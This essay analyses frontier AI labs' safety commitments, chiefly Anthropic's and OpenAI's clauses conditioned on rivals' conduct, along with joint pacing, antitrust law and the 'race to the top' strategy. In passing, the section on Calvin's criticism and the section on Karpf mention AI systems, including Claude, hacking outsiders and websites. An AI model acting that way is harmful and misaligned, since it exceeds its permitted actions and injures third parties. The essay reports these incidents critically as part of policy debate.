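If a careless follower can push a leader to loosen its safeguards, the leader's promises about that situation matter. Several labs' safety policies include commitments that depend on what their rivals do.

### Anthropic's promise before and after February 2026

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless it had adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) lists capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon, and the safeguards each one requires. If a model in training needed stronger security than Anthropic had, the company would "pause training" until the security was ready.

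This promise applied whether or not Anthropic had a lead, but a footnote contained an exception. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protections, or was about to, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own model would add little to the danger. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

Anthropic rewrote its safety policy on 24 February 2026. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. An appendix describes when competitors' positions will lead Anthropic to delay a "highly capable" model.

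In the first case, if Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". In the second case, if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it will delay until it is at least as careful as they are.

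| | Strong evidence that rivals are careful | No such evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear evidence of a lead** | Delay while the lead lasts | Delay while the lead lasts |
| **No clear evidence of a lead** | Delay until as careful as the rivals | No promise to delay |

Anthropic can still choose to wait in the last case, since it clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit (Anthropic, 2026). When it postponed pretraining in November, its best public model was level with OpenAI's, so it seems to have done more than the appendix required.

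The appendix also covers only highly capable models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's help with research has probably doubled the pace of progress. Skill at hacking, the reason for the Mythos delay, would not be enough. In October, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, which suggests that the company may be near the second threshold, although the policy uses a different baseline.

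Even when the first case applies, delaying shrinks the lead that the duty to delay depends on. In the earlier example of a leader that halts with a 5-point lead, the gap shrinks to 2 points after three months. The appendix does not define "significant", but if Anthropic considered 2 points too small to be significant, its duty would end at that point, whether or not the safety work was finished.

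### OpenAI's clause and its counterparts

OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards against a dangerous capability if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a model with that capability and without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI must announce it publicly, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain stricter than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause that month.

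OpenAI's rules require it to keep its safeguards until it has confirmed that a rival is careless, while Anthropic's require it to delay only if it has clear evidence of a lead. Such evidence will be rare while the leading labs are as close as Anthropic and OpenAI were in November.

Having such a clause doesn't mean a lab will use it. A week after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the Critical level in hacking and would need stronger safeguards. (Astra may have been too far ahead of GLM-5.3 for the comparison to justify anything weaker.)

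OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but the Astra announcement still linked to the 2025 version. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was working on a new version by then. The new version could change the clause about rivals.

Google DeepMind and Meta published policies in February 2025 that also depended on other developers. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta reserved its most serious risk category for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. A Meta model might therefore fall outside that category if a competitor had already released an equally dangerous one.

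### Who decides, and on what evidence

| | Anthropic, 2025 | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, from February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | The chief executive and the same officer, sometimes with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| **Evidence about rivals** | A rival has passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or soon will | Rigorous confirmation that a rival lacks comparable safeguards | Clear evidence of a lead to start a delay, and loss of belief in it to end one |
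| **What the lab may relax** | Its required safeguards | Its safeguards against the danger in question | Its duty to delay |
| **What the public learns** | The new policy and an acknowledgement of the overall risk | That OpenAI has lowered its safeguards, with evidence that they are still stricter than the rival's | A partly redacted report |

Anthropic's board and the trust must both approve its risk report if the danger from other companies' models is a major factor in the decision to go ahead. The report must then compare Anthropic's capabilities and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected the decision. If Anthropic redacts important parts of a report on a highly capable model, at least one outside reviewer must see an almost complete version and comment publicly.

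These are real checks, but the reviewer sees only Anthropic's evidence and can't look inside OpenAI. Anthropic's leaders also decide whether a comparison with rivals is important enough to need the board's approval.

### How one mistake can release two labs

Suppose two hypothetical labs, Elm and Fir, both have strict safeguards, and each may loosen them if it believes the other has done so.

1. A tester at Elm gets a harmful answer from Fir's model. Fir would have detected the misuse and closed the account, but the tester stops too soon to find out. Elm wrongly concludes that Fir has loosened its safeguards.
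2. Elm loosens its own.
3. Fir tests Elm's model, correctly finds that its safeguards are weaker, and loosens its own.
4. Elm tests Fir's model again and finds what it expected.

Elm's mistaken belief is now true. Neither lab wanted to be the first to loosen its safeguards, but these rules don't require either lab to tighten them again.

If each of two labs has a 5% chance of making this mistake in any quarter, the probability that at least one of them makes it within two years is 56%. With five labs it is 87%, and one lab's mistake could release all five from their commitments.

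OpenAI's requirement to stay stricter than its rival would help if both labs had adopted it and could measure each other accurately. Elm would then discover that Fir was still strict and would have to tighten its own safeguards again. But an outsider can test a model's filters much more easily than its account monitoring, so labs may underestimate each other. Suppose both labs block 99% of attacks, and each always underestimates the other's rate by 10 percentage points. Elm thinks Fir blocks 89% and lowers its own rate to 90%. Fir then thinks Elm blocks 80% and lowers its rate to 81%. After another round, Elm blocks 72% and Fir blocks 63%, and each still believes it is stricter than the other. OpenAI's promise to publish evidence for its comparison would give the other lab a chance to correct the mistake.

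Under Anthropic's second case, a lab could end its delay just because it became less sure that its rival was careful. Suppose two labs, Elm and Fir, are both waiting because each has strong evidence that the other is careful. If Fir's auditor leaves and isn't replaced, Elm's evidence weakens and its duty to wait lapses, even though Fir is behaving as before. If Elm then resumes work, Fir has good reason to resume too.

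### Are conditional promises better than none?

Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", PC Gamer reported. In Gan's race model, one careful lab among three achieved only about a quarter of the risk reduction that a common rule would, which partly supports Anthropic's argument.

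A conditional promise can also be more credible. Competitors and governments may not believe that a lab would let itself fall far behind to keep its word, but they might believe it if it promised to be as careful as everyone else. A lab that knows its rivals will match its precautions has less to lose by taking them.

But the condition fails when the promise is most needed, because rivals that are close behind and careless make the situation more dangerous and also free Anthropic from its duty to delay. Anthropic wrote in February that it had not yet faced this situation, so it gave up the stronger promise before testing whether it could keep it.

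The rules also encourage bias. A lab has more freedom to release a model if it believes that its rivals are careless, or so capable that it has no lead over them. Employees who want to release a model therefore have a reason to look for evidence of both. OpenAI's demand for rigorous confirmation guards against this bias better than Anthropic's wording does.

Small additions to risk can add up as well. Suppose one company's unprotected model creates a 10% risk of catastrophe, and four other labs then relax their safeguards because each would add only one percentage point. The total risk rises to 14%, although each of the four could call its own share small. OpenAI's first condition should prevent this, but only if its staff consider what other labs will do in response.

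Changing a promise also has drawbacks. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the old version of the policy as a commitment to pause if the required protections weren't ready in time. Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic had warned in a footnote to the old version that it might lower its safeguards because of a rival, but outsiders now have reason to doubt whether the current promises will last.

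Neither Anthropic's appendix nor OpenAI's clause makes an exception for a lab that is short of money. As written, Anthropic's rule would require Cedar, which has a nine-month lead and ten weeks of cash, to delay even if that bankrupted it. Both companies' rules treat a lab's competitive position as the obstacle to delay, perhaps because losing ground to a careless rival is easier to defend in public as a reason not to wait than losing revenue.

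### Slowing every lab together

If all the leading labs slowed down by the same amount, none would need a lead over the others to delay a release. The employees' statement of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to help develop the means for such a slowdown, but it did not ask for an immediate one or propose a speed.

Some signatories added their own conditions. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, thought that pacing would work only if it was international, and that doing it badly could make things worse. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms before the government became involved. Axios reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company helped draft the statement.

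In September, Amodei proposed a plan with three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators such as METR lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
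3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei asked governments to require it of every frontier company. The steps need not happen in order, but the first would make the other two easier to enforce. Evaluators inside both Elm and Fir could have told each lab that the other's safeguards were intact, if they were allowed to share this.

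Under the second step, the length of a delay would be limited by the whole group's lead over China instead of each lab's lead over its American rivals. The lead over China is only months long. Only the third step would remove that limit, and it is probably the hardest to achieve.

OpenAI also supports pacing in principle. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action by the labs and for government measures that change the labs' incentives and help with monitoring. The company promised concrete proposals on pacing "soon".

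The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September by Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, is much more modest. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the results. The signatories will also meet regularly to develop safety standards.

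The Accord sets no speed limit and creates no legal duties. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that President Trump called the Accord "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Its audits might make each company more careful, but each company's audit reports go to its own board. Unless the auditors also publish their findings, a lab will still have to guess how careful its rivals are.

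### The antitrust obstacle

AI labs that privately agree to slow down risk violating American competition law. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among competitors to release models later resembles a cartel's promise to produce less. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need the government's support.

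Public safety may not be an adequate defence in an antitrust case. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from badly designed structures. Courts have good reason to distrust agreements to go slowly, because companies can use them to delay safety improvements as easily as dangerous products. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back the development of pollution controls, and they settled the case.

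Labs can legally slow down in several ways. Each can do so on its own, or they can jointly ask the government for rules, as their employees did in July. They can also agree on how to test models, as the Accord's signatories plan to do, which usually carries less antitrust risk than agreeing on release dates. Congress could also pass an antitrust exemption. During the 2020 pandemic, the government used an existing law, the Defense Production Act, to let competing medical suppliers coordinate with some protection from antitrust claims.

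Policies that depend on what rivals do partly substitute for an agreement, since each lab publishes its own rule and then reacts to what the others do. This is probably safer legally than a joint promise, though a lab that publicly offered to delay releases if its competitors did the same might still attract a regulator's attention.

### Would joint pacing protect the incumbents?

Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, meaning that it wants rules that favor it. Leading labs could gain from a joint slowdown because each could spend less on its next model while its current one kept earning money, which would increase its profit slack. Customers would wait longer for better models and might pay more for the old ones.

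How much the leaders gain depends on what the rule limits. Suppose the leader's best model scores 174 on Epoch's index and a follower's scores 164. If the rule limits every lab to gaining 7 points a year, the follower will still be 10 points behind after nine months. But if the rule bars every lab from going above 174 until safety research catches up, a follower gaining 14 points a year will reach 174 in less than nine months. Leaders will therefore tend to prefer a limit on the rate of progress and followers a ceiling on capability, which could make an agreement hard to reach even among labs that all want to slow down.

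Fixed compliance costs also favour big companies. A safety review that costs $50 million is trivial for Anthropic but could ruin a start-up. Anthropic recommends sparing smaller developers from unnecessary burdens, which would partly address this. But an exemption based on company size could exempt a dangerous model, since Z.ai built GLM-5.3 with a tiny fraction of Anthropic's revenue. A rule based on what a model can do would avoid this problem, but someone would have to test small developers' models too.

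## The "race to the top" and its need for a leading position

A lab can try to make its rivals more careful by setting an example, without a law or a joint agreement. Dario Amodei calls this the "race to the top". A company shows that it can build AI responsibly and still succeed, and competition then pushes other companies to copy it. Amodei stresses that the phrase does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

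In November 2026, Amodei described three ways one lab's conduct can spread. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques it publishes. Its practices attract talented people, so competitors match those practices to avoid losing recruits. Its published risk analyses help the public oversee the industry.

He gives the most detail about recruits. Many join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies almost always become "much more interested in X".

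This mechanism should work better for cheap practices than for long delays. Suppose a rival loses 20 recruits a year because it lacks a safety practice, and each recruit is worth $5 million to it. The rival would then pay up to $100 million a year to adopt the practice. That would cover an outside evaluation costing $20 million, but not a two-month release delay that costs $600 million in profit, as in the earlier example. To justify the delay, the rival would have to expect to lose at least 120 recruits without it.

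### What rivals have copied

Some evidence beyond Amodei's word suggests that responsible practices attract staff. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, recalls joining Anthropic in 2024 largely because its people seemed willing to make sacrifices to address AI's risks. Zarkesh, who has since quit and now criticises the company, has little reason to flatter it.

However, Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates who want to seem a good fit for Anthropic have a reason to praise X, so the other company may overestimate how much X matters to recruits. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

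Customer demand can also push labs toward weaker safeguards. According to Constantin, Amodei said in October that rivals sometimes use Anthropic's strict biological safeguards as a selling point against it.

Anthropic's favourite example of imitation is its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the other companies "all followed suit" within a few months. The dates only partly support him:

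| Developer | First comparable policy | Months after Anthropic | Government pressure at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 | Britain had asked labs for safety policies before its November summit |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 | Published days before the Seoul summit |
| Meta | February 2025 | 17 | Published days before the Paris summit, the deadline agreed in Seoul |

OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies are similar in structure to Anthropic's, but large labs facing similar pressure from regulators might have developed them in parallel, as Dubach notes in *Two Anthropics*. METR was also recommending such policies to developers in the autumn of 2023. Governments may have taken the idea partly from Anthropic, in which case Anthropic's example influenced other labs through governments rather than through competition for staff.

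Biological safeguards are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic introduced stricter ones with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT agent two months later. But OpenAI had been warning since February that its models were close to needing them.

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators. Little more than two weeks later, the White House Accord recommended similar steps to the whole industry. That would be very fast for imitation, and the summer's hacking incidents could have prompted both the promise and the recommendation.

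Imitation is therefore plausible in each case, but nobody has shown it. Showing it would take internal documents or testimony from a rival's staff. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, calls the strategy deeply flawed but thinks it has probably improved some of Anthropic's competitors' safety practices.

Rivals have often declined to follow Anthropic's lead in politics. Anthropic was the only major lab to support SB 53, California's 2025 law requiring more transparency from leading AI companies (Fortune, 2025). The following spring, OpenAI and Anthropic backed opposing bills on liability for AI catastrophes (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*).

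Distrust between labs is one obstacle to a race to the top. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) reports that Zarkesh argues a company's example has little influence on labs that don't trust it. A rival that regards Anthropic's safety work as marketing may copy the publicity without doing the safety work.

### Why Anthropic wants money and a place at the front

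Amodei said in October that a company has far more influence on others if it is at the frontier. This makes sense for recruitment, since many researchers want to work on the best models. A successful company also shows that a lab can take its precautions and still succeed. If a struggling lab took the same precautions, its rivals could blame the precautions for its struggles.

Revenue creates the profit slack that pays for delays, and it also gives a company political weight. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) explains that Anthropic has argued for years that leading in AI would give it influence in Washington, which it could use to press for adequate safety laws.

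Two companies that are level at the frontier can both have influence, but a company needs a lead to pause for three months without falling behind. In his November essay, Amodei conceded that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". This is more careful than Anthropic's earlier comment, after the White House Accord, that "you can't do safety from second place".

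The writer Scott Alexander gives a different reason to want a lead. In *Against SURA* (2026), he prefers a worldwide pause but wants a backup plan in case governments never agree to one. In that plan, safety-minded companies get as far ahead as they can. Shortly before superintelligence, they stop and "burn" their lead on alignment research, then release their AI just before the careless companies catch up.

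The two uses of a lead are in conflict, because a company that uses up its lead loses the position that made others want to copy it. That may matter little in the last months before superintelligence, but it matters a lot if the company uses up its lead early.

### Calvin's criticism and Amodei's nine decisions

On 16 October 2026, *Politico* published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would have overridden many state laws and required the government to persuade a court before it could block a model. Safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

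Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the courts' role in protecting against abuse of a substantial power. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that with dangers this large, the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it later.

Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, thought Anthropic's answer still avoided the main issue. According to Mowshowitz, Calvin asked what Anthropic even is and listed nine things that seemed at odds with its image.

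The four about speed were an in-house chip team, $500 billion in deals for computing power, Claude's leading role in 26% of AI development tasks, and heavy spending on accelerating AI research. The two about weaker commitments were the rewritten scaling policy and a separate compliance framework with no binding rules on internal deployment. The last three were the draft bill, the remark about second place, and a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that a misconfiguration, not misaligned goals, best explained incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. Anthropic later retreated from that letter.

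Amodei replied on 21 October by listing nine decisions from the past year that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. He gave few figures, so the costs below are the likely ones.

| Decision | Likely cost | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting SB 53 and other state laws | Hostility from the White House | Anthropic's public statements |
| Strict biological safeguards | Some customers | Which requests Claude refuses, but not most of the attacks it blocks |
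| Delaying Claude Mythos | Part of a lead of several months | The dates, but not the size of the lead |
| Publishing the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Political goodwill | The essay |
| The dispute with the Pentagon over military use | Government business | The public side of the dispute |
| Supporting export controls on chips | Political goodwill | Anthropic's public statements |
| Refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies | Their custom | The rule, but not the lost sales |
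| Publishing long risk reports and model documentation | Staff time, and information useful to rivals | The documents, apart from redactions |
| Giving 5% in stock to a public benefit fund | The owners' wealth | Company filings |

Only the Mythos delay clearly used up part of a lead. The biological safeguards, the Pentagon dispute and the refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies cost Anthropic revenue. The rest mainly used up goodwill or staff time, or reduced the owners' wealth. Export controls may benefit Anthropic, since they slow its Chinese competitors.

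The essay on the list, Amodei (2026), shows why it is hard to judge how much a political position hurts a lab. Amodei writes that transparency laws and chip controls are not enough, but were all that had seemed possible until then. By June, public opinion was turning, so demanding more probably hurt Anthropic less than supporting SB 53 had a year earlier.

Amodei thinks his list far outweighs Calvin's. He described the four items about speed as ordinary business, defended the weaker commitments as necessary for flexibility, and agreed that Anthropic could have handled the other three better. But the lists have no common unit, so nobody can say how many months of delay would offset $500 billion of computing power that will make Anthropic's future models arrive sooner. A list of sacrifices also leaves out any that Anthropic considered and rejected.

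### A lead too valuable to risk

Zarkesh's main objection is that Anthropic employees who believe the company is more likely than its rivals to do good will also believe that it must stay ahead. That belief makes it easier to justify compromises on safety and harder to make any decision that might let a competitor overtake the company.

Under RogerDearnaley's figures, the chance of a good outcome is 80% if Anthropic gets there first and 60% if a rival does. Suppose a safety delay would raise Anthropic's figure to 83%. The delay would then improve the overall odds only if it had less than a 13% chance of handing the lead to the rival. If Anthropic rated the rival at 75%, it could accept a chance of up to 37.5%. So a lab should be less willing to wait the more highly it rates itself relative to its rival.

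Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's strategy drifted, with the company at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then planning to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally coming to see it as desirable to push the frontier. *What could be more topical on the EAF* similarly accuses Anthropic's leaders of giving early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only second-best models.

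The same belief can affect how employees see other labs. When OpenAI voluntarily published data from its pretraining, people at Anthropic were quicker to see this as a competitive tactic than as a sincere attempt to cooperate, according to 杨's summary of the letter, *Anthropic前研究员公开信爆火* (2026). If OpenAI were serious about safety, Anthropic would have a weaker reason to stay ahead of it.

The business analyst Ben Thompson reached a similar conclusion without sharing Zarkesh's worries about AI. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026), he argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to pursue its business interests aggressively.

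In Anthropic's defence, it gave up part of its lead with Mythos, and it postponed pretraining in November, when it had no clear lead. Zarkesh accepts that the November delay was a real investment in safety. But if that delay set Anthropic's research back by only two or three days, it hardly put the company's position at risk. Anthropic has yet to accept a delay that would obviously let a rival overtake it.

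### Speeding up in order to slow down later

Trying to gain a lead may also use up the time the lead was supposed to provide. CA23 suggests that Anthropic's real plan, much like Alexander's, is to race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use its lead to work on alignment. CA23 predicts that this lead will be less than a month.

Suppose Anthropic gains a one-month lead by racing, and its rivals speed up in response, so that dangerous AI arrives three months sooner. Even if Anthropic spends the whole month on safety, the world has lost two months.

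Alexander answers that a month just before superintelligence is worth more than an earlier one because researchers can use extremely capable AI by then. If one late month achieves as much as four earlier ones, the trade is worthwhile. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how much AI can contribute to alignment research by that point, and on whether anyone can trust its work.

Others object to the race itself. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, reports in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it and other prominent critics signed a statement accusing Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, So8res (2026) is unsure whether building such a technology more safely than others could justify building it at all. But a company that takes on this responsibility would have an even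 greater duty to change the circumstances that make it race.

Anthropic can answer that it is asking for laws that would slow everyone down, but the leaked bill weakened that defence. Hashim called the bill much weaker than a competing proposal in Congress, and thought it read as though Anthropic's business interests had won. If a company uses its influence over policy to ask for weak rules, its commercial success has done little for safety.

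### A higher standard that may still be too low

Mowshowitz's objection would apply even if every rival copied Anthropic. He considers its standard "still woefully inadequate", so an industry that met it would still pose a large danger. Anthropic's race to superintelligence also encourages others to race. He thinks raising rivals' standards does not justify this, especially as Amodei admits that a company can influence its rivals from second or joint first place.

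The strength of this argument depends on how hard AI safety turns out to be. Amodei believes that careful training, testing and safeguards can make the risks very small. If so, spreading Anthropic's practices would remove most of the danger. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic looks good if its methods can solve the problem, but he expects them to fall well short. If he is right, the race to the top mostly makes companies slightly more careful, but still not careful enough.

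Raising the standard could still help if it prepared companies for stricter rules. A lab that already works with outside evaluators can comply more easily with a law that gives those evaluators real power. But politicians might treat the existing practices as good enough.

### Can a company restrain itself?

In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) rejects the idea that competition can be made to reward restraint. He argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned", and notes that Amodei was very worried about AI, but not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public.

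The share sale is weak evidence for this. It raised money that can pay for a delay but gave ordinary shareholders almost no say, and Anthropic postponed pretraining 11 days later.

Karpf has a stronger argument about enforcement. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but supervisors are backed by serious government penalties. Karpf thinks METR's role is closer to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse in a fraud scandal. An evaluator can at least warn the public, though Anthropic's redactions in October limited what METR could show.

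Karpf would rather make AI companies liable when their products hack websites, with penalties large enough to make them slow down out of self-interest. He doubts that the industry will ever ask for such penalties. Amodei has since moved closer to this position. In November, he wrote that new AI laws should not weaken companies' existing liability, and that states should be free to go further than Congress in most areas. Anthropic has therefore not relied on its example alone, though it may prefer rules that suit it.

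### If rivals would have been slower without Anthropic

Whether the strategy does more good than harm depends on how fast the other labs would have moved without Anthropic. Suppose that the risk of catastrophe rises by one percentage point for each month sooner that dangerous AI arrives, and that Anthropic's example lowers the risk by five points if it leads and by three if it is a close second. If competition from Anthropic does speed up the field, dangerous AI arrives eight months sooner if Anthropic leads, but only two months sooner if it is second.

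| Change in the risk of catastrophe | Rivals would have moved as fast anyway | Rivals speed up because of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads | 5 points lower | 3 points higher |
| Anthropic is a close second | 3 points lower | 1 point lower |

Anthropic should lead if rivals would have moved as fast anyway. If Anthropic makes them speed up, it does harm by leading but some good in second place. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

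The first assumption fits Anthropic's early years fairly well. ChatGPT led Google to rush out Bard while Anthropic was still holding back Claude, and OpenAI mostly set the pace until late 2025. The second assumption has become more plausible since then, as Anthropic has progressed faster and its models have set records. Zarkesh thinks competition from Anthropic may have pushed OpenAI and Google to focus more on self-improving AI, and that Chinese labs may have advanced faster by distilling Anthropic's models.

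Without Anthropic, however, many of its researchers would probably be working at OpenAI or Google, which might then have moved faster. Its investors' money might have gone to those companies too.

With the invented figures, leading is better than second place only if it brings dangerous AI forward by less than two extra months. This comparison omits the value of a lead during a pause. A company in second place may have nearly as much influence on its rivals' everyday practices, but it has no lead to use up if it suddenly needs three months to make a dangerous model safe.
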